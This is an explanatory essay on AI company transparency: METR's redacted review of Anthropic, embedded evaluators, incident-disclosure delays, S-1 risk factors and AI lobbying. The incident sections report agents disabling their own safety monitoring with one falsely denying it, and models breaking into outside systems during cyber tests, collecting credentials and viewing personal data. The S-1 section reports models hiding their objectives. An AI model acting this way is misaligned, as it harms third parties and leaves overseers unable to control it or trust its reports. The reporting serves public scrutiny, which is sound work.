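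Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in an X post that the Associated Press reported. He agreed with many of METR's findings and conceded that the redactions made those findings harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

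This defence of the redactions is stronger than the usual appeal to trade secrets. If AI is speeding up AI research dangerously, a description of how Anthropic did it could help its rivals do the same. But the argument also suits Anthropic, because the passages that would be most dangerous in a competitor's hands are also the ones whose disclosure would most hurt its business. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text would have helped anyone.

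A similar problem arose earlier in 2026, when Anthropic made the more reassuring claim that a jump in its models' abilities came from human research and not from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as saying that its most direct evidence for this was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly". External reviewers received more detail. Anthropic has therefore withheld evidence for both reassuring and alarming claims, so it is less likely to be redacting only bad news.

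METR at least published a table showing what kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Unlike readers of an ordinary company report, METR's readers know that the evidence exists and that an outsider found it persuasive. But METR admitted that they have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

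That judgment was uncertain. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing all the evidence might have started a better-informed argument but not settled it.

### Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold

According to Cotra, the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and it must be plausible that AI, rather than something like extra computing power, is responsible.

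In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report and thought the company had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended its S-1, the filing a company makes before first selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

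Anthropic could therefore accept the consequences of meeting the threshold without agreeing that its current models had doubled the pace of research. Anthropic and METR may genuinely disagree about how to measure the speedup. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had an unusually slow spell before late 2025, METR's comparison would make the later speedup look larger.

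The policy's wording makes the August statement harder to defend. An expectation was enough under the policy, so a company with an estimate just below 2 needed to ask whether it expected the figure to rise. "Not yet by a factor of 2" described only the present. Anthropic may have had reasons to think the figure wouldn't rise, or may not have been confident enough that it would to call that an expectation.

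Changes to the policy also make it difficult to compare one risk report with the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research and another for new biological and chemical weapons. The second used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people making such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The company may have good technical reasons for the change, but a reader who saw only that the models were below the threshold could miss that its definition had changed.

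### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It compared the six people involved to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

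A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, which could matter if a report covers a model the company is about to release.

Losing the veto is an improvement, because a company with a veto can block a damaging review and readers may never learn that anyone wrote it. If the company can only redact, it has to leave something for people to ask about. But redaction still gives it considerable power. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October 2025, May 2026 or October 2026 reviews, then removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, which drew on far more private data. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems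 as well as it does. If it succeeds, METR will know much more than before, but Anthropic will still decide how much of that the public can see.

Evaluators also have reason to stay on good terms with the companies they evaluate. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, but it used free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, so it doesn't seem to need Anthropic's money. It does need access, which a company could refuse next time. METR called one of Anthropic's statements inaccurate in the May review, which suggests that the risk of losing access hasn't made it timid. Anthropic expanded METR's access afterwards.

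Even an independent evaluator with full access would struggle to say exactly what "low" risk means. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardized claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger. METR and Anthropic could both call a risk low while one meant a 1 in 100 chance and the other meant 1 in 10,000. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything.

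### How long incidents take to reach the public

Risk reports depend heavily on judgment, but a delay in disclosing an incident can be measured. The time between the incident and its disclosure shows how long the public, or a victim, went without knowing about it.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the company didn't tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

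Anthropic took longer to disclose one of its own incidents. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed this on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A third case became public much sooner because a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, was running the test. Claude Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, and the institute published a report on August 4.

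| Incident | Date | First notice | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | June 2026 | OpenAI tells the Australian government in September 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters another organisation's systems | January 2026 | Anthropic publishes the case on September 9, 2026 | Over 7 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 affects real people and organisations in a UK test | July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute publishes its report on August 4, 2026 | Under 5 weeks |

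The lengths of these delays don't show which company was more honest, because a company can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic found the January incident only in August and published within about six weeks, so most of the delay came from poor detection. The company had already searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three similar incidents on July 30, but it had missed a set of transcripts that staff later came across while gathering files for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

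The prospect of outside review led Anthropic to discover something new about its own model. In the Medicare case, a fair judgment of OpenAI depends on when its staff first learned of the breach. If they knew in June, the company left a government unaware of a breach of its own data all summer. If they learned in September, they reported it promptly but had failed to notice what their agent was doing.

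A full explanation usually takes longer than the first notice. Anthropic published its own analysis of the Mythos 5 test, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, on October 23, 2026, 80 days after the institute's report. A delay like this is easier to excuse because people already knew what had happened, and a hasty account of the cause could have been wrong.

OpenAI has sometimes disclosed incidents before it could explain them. On October 20 it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). "Benign" understates the seriousness of disabling a safeguard, but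 OpenAI told readers what had happened and how little it understood, an admission that a cautious lawyer would probably have removed.

The number of incidents a company publishes doesn't reliably show which company has had the most. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents. One detects 60 and publishes 30, and the other detects 10 and publishes all of them. The first will seem to have three times as many incidents, and the second will seem completely open, although it missed 90. Outsiders would need to know how each company searches as well as what it found. Anthropic gave some of this information when it described the size of its transcript search.

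### Companies that chose to be checked

For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, including their chains of thought, and to private evidence about whether the companies could control their agents. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could decide which non-public evidence METR used in the public report. Any of the four could also have withdrawn without the public knowing.

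That last condition makes it hard to learn much from who took part, because readers can't tell a company that left from one that never joined. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the report would have listed the same four names. METR presumably accepted the condition because companies might otherwise have refused to take part, and a report on four willing companies is more useful than no report.

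Companies also differ in how much they have let METR publish about their risk reports. All five reviews of risk reports on METR's list are about Anthropic. METR has evaluated OpenAI's models and spent three weeks testing its internal monitoring, finding several new weaknesses, but it hasn't published a similar series comparing OpenAI's public risk claims with a private version. The 1.97 case therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is less candid than its competitors, which may have larger discrepancies that they haven't let any outsider look for.

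Companies that volunteer for review are more likely to believe that their files will withstand scrutiny, so the bias here is probably the reverse of that in the tobacco and PFAS archives, which came from companies already facing accusations. If even a volunteer's public report can be more reassuring than its private one, similar differences are probably common at other companies, although five reviews of one company can't show how common.

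Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports, but The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not done so. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should see METR's full report. Congress could also subpoena companies that have never given METR access.

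## What companies tell investors

METR could read Anthropic's private risk reports only because Anthropic let it, but US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors what could go wrong. They do this in an S-1 before they first sell shares and in a 10-K every year afterwards. Both forms have a "risk factors" section, where the company must list the main things that could harm an investment in it. Companies describe dangers there that they would never mention in an advertisement, but they have legal reasons to do so whether or not they are worried.

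### Why lawyers list every danger

A company can break US securities law by leaving out a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If it does this in an S-1, people who bought the shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the offering, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. A false or incomplete 10-K can also lead to fines, lawsuits or even criminal charges, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*

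The threat of a lawsuit matters because no regulator vouches for what the company writes. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the usual notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

A company's lawyers have a reason to warn investors about even unlikely dangers, though its marketing staff benefit from leaving them out. Suppose investors would win $4 billion in a lawsuit if a certain disaster happened and the company had never mentioned it. Adding a paragraph about it to a long list of warnings would put off a few buyers and cost the company $1 million. The paragraph is worth adding if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 4,000. A reader who sees the warning can infer that the lawyers thought the chance was higher than that, but can't tell whether the company's engineers would put it at 0.1 percent or 20 percent.

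Lawyers might list human extinction as a risk even though nobody would be left to sue, because fear of extinction could bring protests and regulation long before any disaster. A company whose staff have publicly predicted a catastrophe would also find it hard to explain why its S-1 didn't mention one.

Companies can also be sued for describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. Facebook warned in its 10-K for 2016 that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Shareholders sued, saying that Facebook already knew the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let their case go ahead in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal the next year. The risk of such lawsuits may explain why Anthropic tells investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing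 devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

Candor can also create legal risk. Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. The chatbot subscribers suing over the alleged slowdown pact are already using such statements in their case.

### Thirty thousand annual reports

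Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. They searched the filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" and found over 110,000 matches. They checked 385 of these by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI.

The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent in the 2020 filings to 43 percent in the 2024 filings. It was still only about 6 percent in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

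Much of this growth came from companies that seem to have little to do with AI. In 2024, 26 percent of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7 percent did the reverse. Some of the 26 percent may have been worried about hackers or competitors who use AI, but the figures are also consistent with law firms having started to add a standard paragraph to their clients' filings.

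Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues then read 495 sentences about AI from the 2024 filings of 50 companies. They chose 20 companies at random, 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time but didn't describe it as part of their business, and the ten largest US technology companies. They set aside 51 sentences that didn't describe a risk, such as headings or "we use AI". The companies mostly wrote about legal and competitive risks, such as uncertain regulation, disputes over intellectual property and the high cost of investing in AI. The researchers also found that companies were paying more attention to cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems. But many of the disclosures were generic or didn't explain what the company was doing about the problem.

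A company can mention AI risk to investors without conceding that AI is dangerous. For example, it can warn that laws restricting AI might hurt its business. An executive who thought fears about AI were foolish could honestly sign that warning, because those fears could still lead to laws that cost the company money.

The count can't show why more companies now mention AI. They may be using it more, copying each other, or responding to pressure from the SEC, which has repeatedly asked for more accurate and specific disclosures. Earlier research found that companies often under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators stepped in. Companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether those disclosures became more useful.

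### Overstated claims about AI

The SEC has also punished companies for making AI sound better than it is, which its former chair Gary Gensler called "AI-washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about how they used AI. Shareholders have sued companies for failing to warn them about the risks of using AI.

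The SEC's cases concerned companies that exaggerated their AI's ability rather than its danger, but the two overlap if critics such as Ng are right that executives use warnings of danger to attract investors. Repeating such warnings in an S-1 is much riskier than making a vague prediction on a podcast, because buyers of the shares could sue if the company knew the warnings were false. Warnings that appear in an S-1 are therefore somewhat less likely to be pure advertising.

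### What Anthropic disclosed

The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1, published on October 26, 2026, run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing Meta made before it went public in 2012 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The difference is weak evidence of how dangerous the two companies are. Quantinuum used 50,400 words, though the quantum computers it builds aren't expected to act outside human control. Anthropic also had to explain five classes of stock and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments.

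In the most quoted sentence, Anthropic wrote cautiously that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and outside it that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in its risk factors.

Anthropic's warnings about its own models are more informative. The company wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research. A model that pursued the wrong goals could therefore undermine the work meant to catch it.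 A lawyer adding standard warnings would be unlikely to think of this risk, so it probably came from researchers. This suggests that at least some of what they know reached investors.

Anthropic was similarly direct about misuse. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. This statement matches what the company said when it revised its threshold for such weapons.

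Anthropic also warned investors that an AI catastrophe could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Shavell analysed the same problem, but Anthropic presented it as a gap in the company's protection.

Other warnings concern how people might react to AI. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models were not at fault. This risk comes from the shared reputation that King, Lenox and Barnett described.

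Anthropic's safety policies have also created political risks. The company would not agree to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. An executive reading this could conclude that strict safety policies are a risk to shareholders.

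A company has to keep an S-1 accurate until the sale, so its lawyers have reason to add bad news as it arrives. On November 2, Anthropic added its statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, two days before the shares began trading.

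### The same incidents in a blog post and a filing

Anthropic also told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. All four incidents were already public, so readers can compare the accounts.

Anthropic described the first three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It had started looking for them after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the models could reach the internet although their instructions said they couldn't. The models attacked real systems using weaknesses such as poor passwords, apparently believing the systems were part of the exercise. Two of the three victims didn't know they had been attacked until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses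 real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or exposed sensitive information. It disclosed the fourth incident, the January case, in September, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* (2026).

One description in the S-1 sounds worse than the July announcement. In it, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and looked at an individual's personal information. If this was one of the first three incidents, the July announcement was too reassuring. But it may have been the fourth, in which case the accounts don't conflict. Anthropic also told investors it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

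The filing reported the same four incidents as Anthropic's public posts and gave a similar explanation. The company's lawyers didn't make it add or omit any incidents.

### Extinction in a speech and in a filing

The gap is wider for extinction. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. In September, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to the website The State of AI. The sentence in the S-1 includes no probability, and "concerns have been raised" doesn't show whether the company's leaders share those concerns.

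Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

Someone who believes that AI companies exaggerate danger could conclude the opposite, that Amodei's speeches are inflated and the S-1 is milder because it's the one document where exaggeration could get the company sued. Or the lawyers may have disliked a number that nobody can verify. If Amodei had written "10 to 25 percent" in the S-1, an investor could have asked what evidence he had for it.

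The wording alone can't show whether Anthropic toned down its warning for investors or exaggerates the danger in public, but other evidence makes the second explanation less likely. If Anthropic were exaggerating, its staff should be calmer in private. Yet Hubinger and Marks spoke of severe danger under their own names, and the anonymous employees who talked to Axios were worried about the company's latest unreleased models. These employees may not represent the whole staff, and they aren't the executives who approved the S-1.

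Before the filing, The State of AI argued that Anthropic had risked unusually little by discussing existential risk, since doing so helped it stand out from competitors. Directors and officers would have to put their names to any such statement in the S-1. That made the filing a tougher test than a speech, but still weak evidence of what the company believed, because leaving extinction out after Hubinger's post would have been legally dangerous. A company that privately thought the risk was tiny might have written much the same sentence to protect itself from its own employees' remarks.

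### Other companies' filings

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and its prospectus also covered xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Risk factors filled 38 of the prospectus's more than 250 pages, according to Ortutay, compared with 93 of 335 for Anthropic. SpaceX warned that xAI's chatbot, Grok, might produce "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" and that this could cause "reputational damage" or drive away users and advertisers. Gizmodo noted that SpaceX described its reliance on natural gas as a regulatory matter, not as something that might anger people living with the pollution.

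Musk has warned about AI catastrophe for years, but the passage on Grok is about an ordinary product fault. SpaceX measured that fault by what it might cost the company, rather than by the harm to women whose faces appeared in the images.

OpenAI's warnings to investors aren't public yet. When it submitted its confidential draft in June, it said it hadn't decided when to sell shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the sale was now likely in 2027. Companies that use this confidential process must eventually publish their earlier drafts too, so researchers will be able to see which dangers OpenAI added or removed between drafts.

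Big listed technology companies have discussed AI in their 10-Ks for years. By early 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet had told investors that flawed or controversial AI products could damage their reputations. Meta has since warned about harmful content, bias and misinformation from AI. In the sample that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read, the ten largest technology companies wrote about 21 sentences each on AI, compared with about 9 for companies chosen at random.

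Nvidia contrasts with Anthropic because its chief executive, Huang, bluntly rejects predictions of catastrophe. In its 10-K of February 2025, Nvidia warned that AI could have unintended consequences, and that controversy over AI's effects on society could harm the company's reputation or make it liable. Neither warning contradicts Huang's claim of a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, so Nvidia did not admit to investors in this filing what he denies on television.

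The comparison shows that legal caution doesn't automatically produce a warning about extinction. Nvidia's lawyers have as much reason as Anthropic's to list every danger, and Nvidia sells the chips that a dangerous system might run on. The most likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's leaders had been talking about extinction for years. Their earlier statements shaped what the lawyers had to include, so the S-1 doesn't independently confirm that those statements were sincere.

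### Harm to shareholders and harm to everyone else

Risk factors describe what could hurt an investment. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic's S-1 covers what AI might cost its shareholders but not how its products might harm other people. The S-1 lists catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents as possible expenses for Anthropic.

Chakravorti compared Anthropic's document with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with Oxfam. The register includes the cases of a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills declined after relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and didn't mention the loss of skills at all. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement",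 explaining among other things who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

Some of this is unfair to Anthropic. An S-1 exists to inform investors, and several of the harms in the register did not involve Anthropic's products. The Dutch scandal happened before the company was founded, and the Kenyan workers were labelling text for OpenAI. Chakravorti also created the register that he uses to judge the filing.

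Anthropic has less excuse than most companies for considering only its shareholders, because it is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. It must also report periodically on how it has served those people, and Chakravorti says its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

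The omission also fits the theory that companies are more open about dangers that make their products look powerful. Anthropic wrote at length about models that can hide their goals or help make weapons, but not about doctors getting worse at their jobs because they trust the software too much. Discussing that risk would not help sell the software. But lawyers may have left out the loss of skills because it seemed unlikely to cost shareholders much, so the S-1 is only weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding it.

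Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. Its IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for $83 and opened 34 percent higher, at $111.50, on November 19, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

Investors could have believed the warnings and still valued Anthropic's shares as they did. *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical column by the news site Semafor, asked how lawyers would handle the possibility that a company might end civilization. For an investor, that possibility barely affects the share price. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone, her government bonds and her house are also 10 percent likely to become worthless, so the risk gives her no reason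 to prefer them to Anthropic's shares. But a 10 percent chance of an accident that ruined Anthropic and left everyone else alive should lower the value of its shares by about a tenth. We can therefore learn something from the price about how likely investors think that kind of accident is, but almost nothing about whether they expect to survive.

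## What companies do when safety costs them money

A company can warn about AI risk at little expense, whether in an executive's speech or in an S-1 filing. Its lobbying, its positions on particular bills and its record of keeping promises may be better evidence of what it believes, if an observer can estimate what each act cost the company and what it earned.

### Lobbying in Washington

US companies must regularly disclose how much they spend lobbying the federal government. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, records for both, according to *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026). In the second quarter they spent $3.17 million combined, and Anthropic's spending alone overtook Nvidia's, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

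Lobbying spending set another record in the third quarter. The Verge counted $5.8 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together, while POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the total at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The two counts probably used different methods, and POGO may be including some payments that others leave out. POGO's total was 23 percent higher than its second-quarter figure, which must therefore have been about $6.1 million, but Stan's figures imply less than $5.2 million for the three companies in that quarter.

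These sums are modest for the industry. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). The sums are also small relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter. With $65 billion in annual revenue, it takes in that much about every 16 minutes.

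Lobbying totals don't show which way a company pushed, so an investigator has to look at its position on particular bills. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, but a company can lobby on safety standards to strengthen or weaken them. Some of the companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic has paid for campaigns to get it, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

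### Regulation in general and bills in particular

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had sent European officials a white paper on the EU's planned AI Act, which Time magazine obtained and published in June 2023. The draft law set its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, and some lawmakers wanted to apply that label to general-purpose models. OpenAI objected that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but conceded that people could use it in high-risk ways.

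It was reasonable to believe that GPT-3, an early language model that often wrote nonsense, was not high-risk in itself. That belief was also convenient for GPT-3's developer, because it would have left the heaviest duties with the businesses that built products on the model. The final law didn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but it gave their developers a separate set of duties.

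California's SB 1047 was a harder test. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive companies out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing penalties for companies whose models hadn't yet hurt anyone. After legislators made several of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

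A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to be open about catastrophic risk. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill. It asked Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal rules as complying with California's. Both companies welcomed the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53, while calling for a national law.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
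|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not high-risk; signed the Act's voluntary code of practice in 2025 | Signed the code of practice in 2025 | In force since August 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | Signed in December 2025 |
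| Federal override of state AI laws | Asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025 | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws in June 2025, but drafted a bill in 2026 that would override some of them | Senate removed the ten-year ban in July 2025 |

OpenAI has been much more supportive of regulation in general than of the bills that would have cost it most. It may still have opposed those bills in good faith. Fifty different state laws would be a nuisance, and several academics and Democratic members of Congress also disliked SB 1047. One test of good faith is whether a company supports an equally strict rule without the feature it objected to. OpenAI's objection to state laws would be more convincing if it backed a national law with liability as strong as SB 1047's.

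Anthropic's record is better, but supporting safety legislation has cost it little. It already published a safety policy and reports on its models before SB 53 required them, so the law mainly affected rivals that published less. The changes it requested to SB 1047 also reduced its legal exposure.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could have blocked a model under the bill only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised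 to rewrite it.

Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed stricter rules. In passages that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei wrote that government agencies, or organisations they license, should test frontier models. He also wrote that the government should be able to block a model's release, and its training or use inside a company, if the model presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". He wanted a defined administrative process for using this power, and didn't limit the power to imminent catastrophes.

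In October, Anthropic therefore privately asked Congress for less than its chief executive publicly asked for in November. It may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may have based the October bill on what it thought Congress would pass and the November essay on what it thought was right. The next draft it gives to legislators should show which explanation is correct, if people outside Congress can read it.

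### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies can also try to influence who writes the laws. Much of their election money goes to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give directly to candidates. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and a few individuals, including Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, had given more than $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and similar groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

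The best known of these groups is Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman helped to fund. It says it wants a single national AI policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. Meta runs its own committees, which focus on state elections, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million. On the other side, Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. If Campaign Legal Center's total includes all of that $40 million, the other donors gave at least $140 million, about three and a half times as much.

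Anthropic earns $40 million in about five and a half hours, so the gift was a small sacrifice. But it made enemies when Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration. The gift is also open to the usual suspicion of self-interest. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

The two sides opposed each other in a Manhattan congressional race. Groups linked to Anthropic mounted a $10 million effort for Alex Bores, a state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future campaigned against him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. The money may not have decided the race, because Lasher also had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman whom they were running to replace. Democrats won the November midterms, but both networks had supported candidates from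 both parties, so the national result doesn't show which network got more for its money.

Leading the Future targeted Bores because of his AI law, but some of its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration officers use. The group would have had good reason to talk about AI regulation if voters disliked it, so its choice of message suggests that it expected the subject to help Bores. The donors may sincerely think the danger is exaggerated, but they made little effort to persuade Manhattan's Democrats of that.

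Brockman helped pay for a campaign against Bores, the sponsor of one of the few American laws on catastrophic AI risk, but in November he signed a call for limits on superintelligence. He could reconcile the two by saying that he wants national limits, not state ones. But legislators considering a safety bill will have noticed what happened to Bores, and that distinction may not reassure them.

### Promises that became expensive

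Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, committed the company not to train more dangerous models unless it had suitable safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker promise to publish regular risk reports, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Voss (2026) notes in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, cited competitive pressure in an interview with Time. Kaplan said it made little sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

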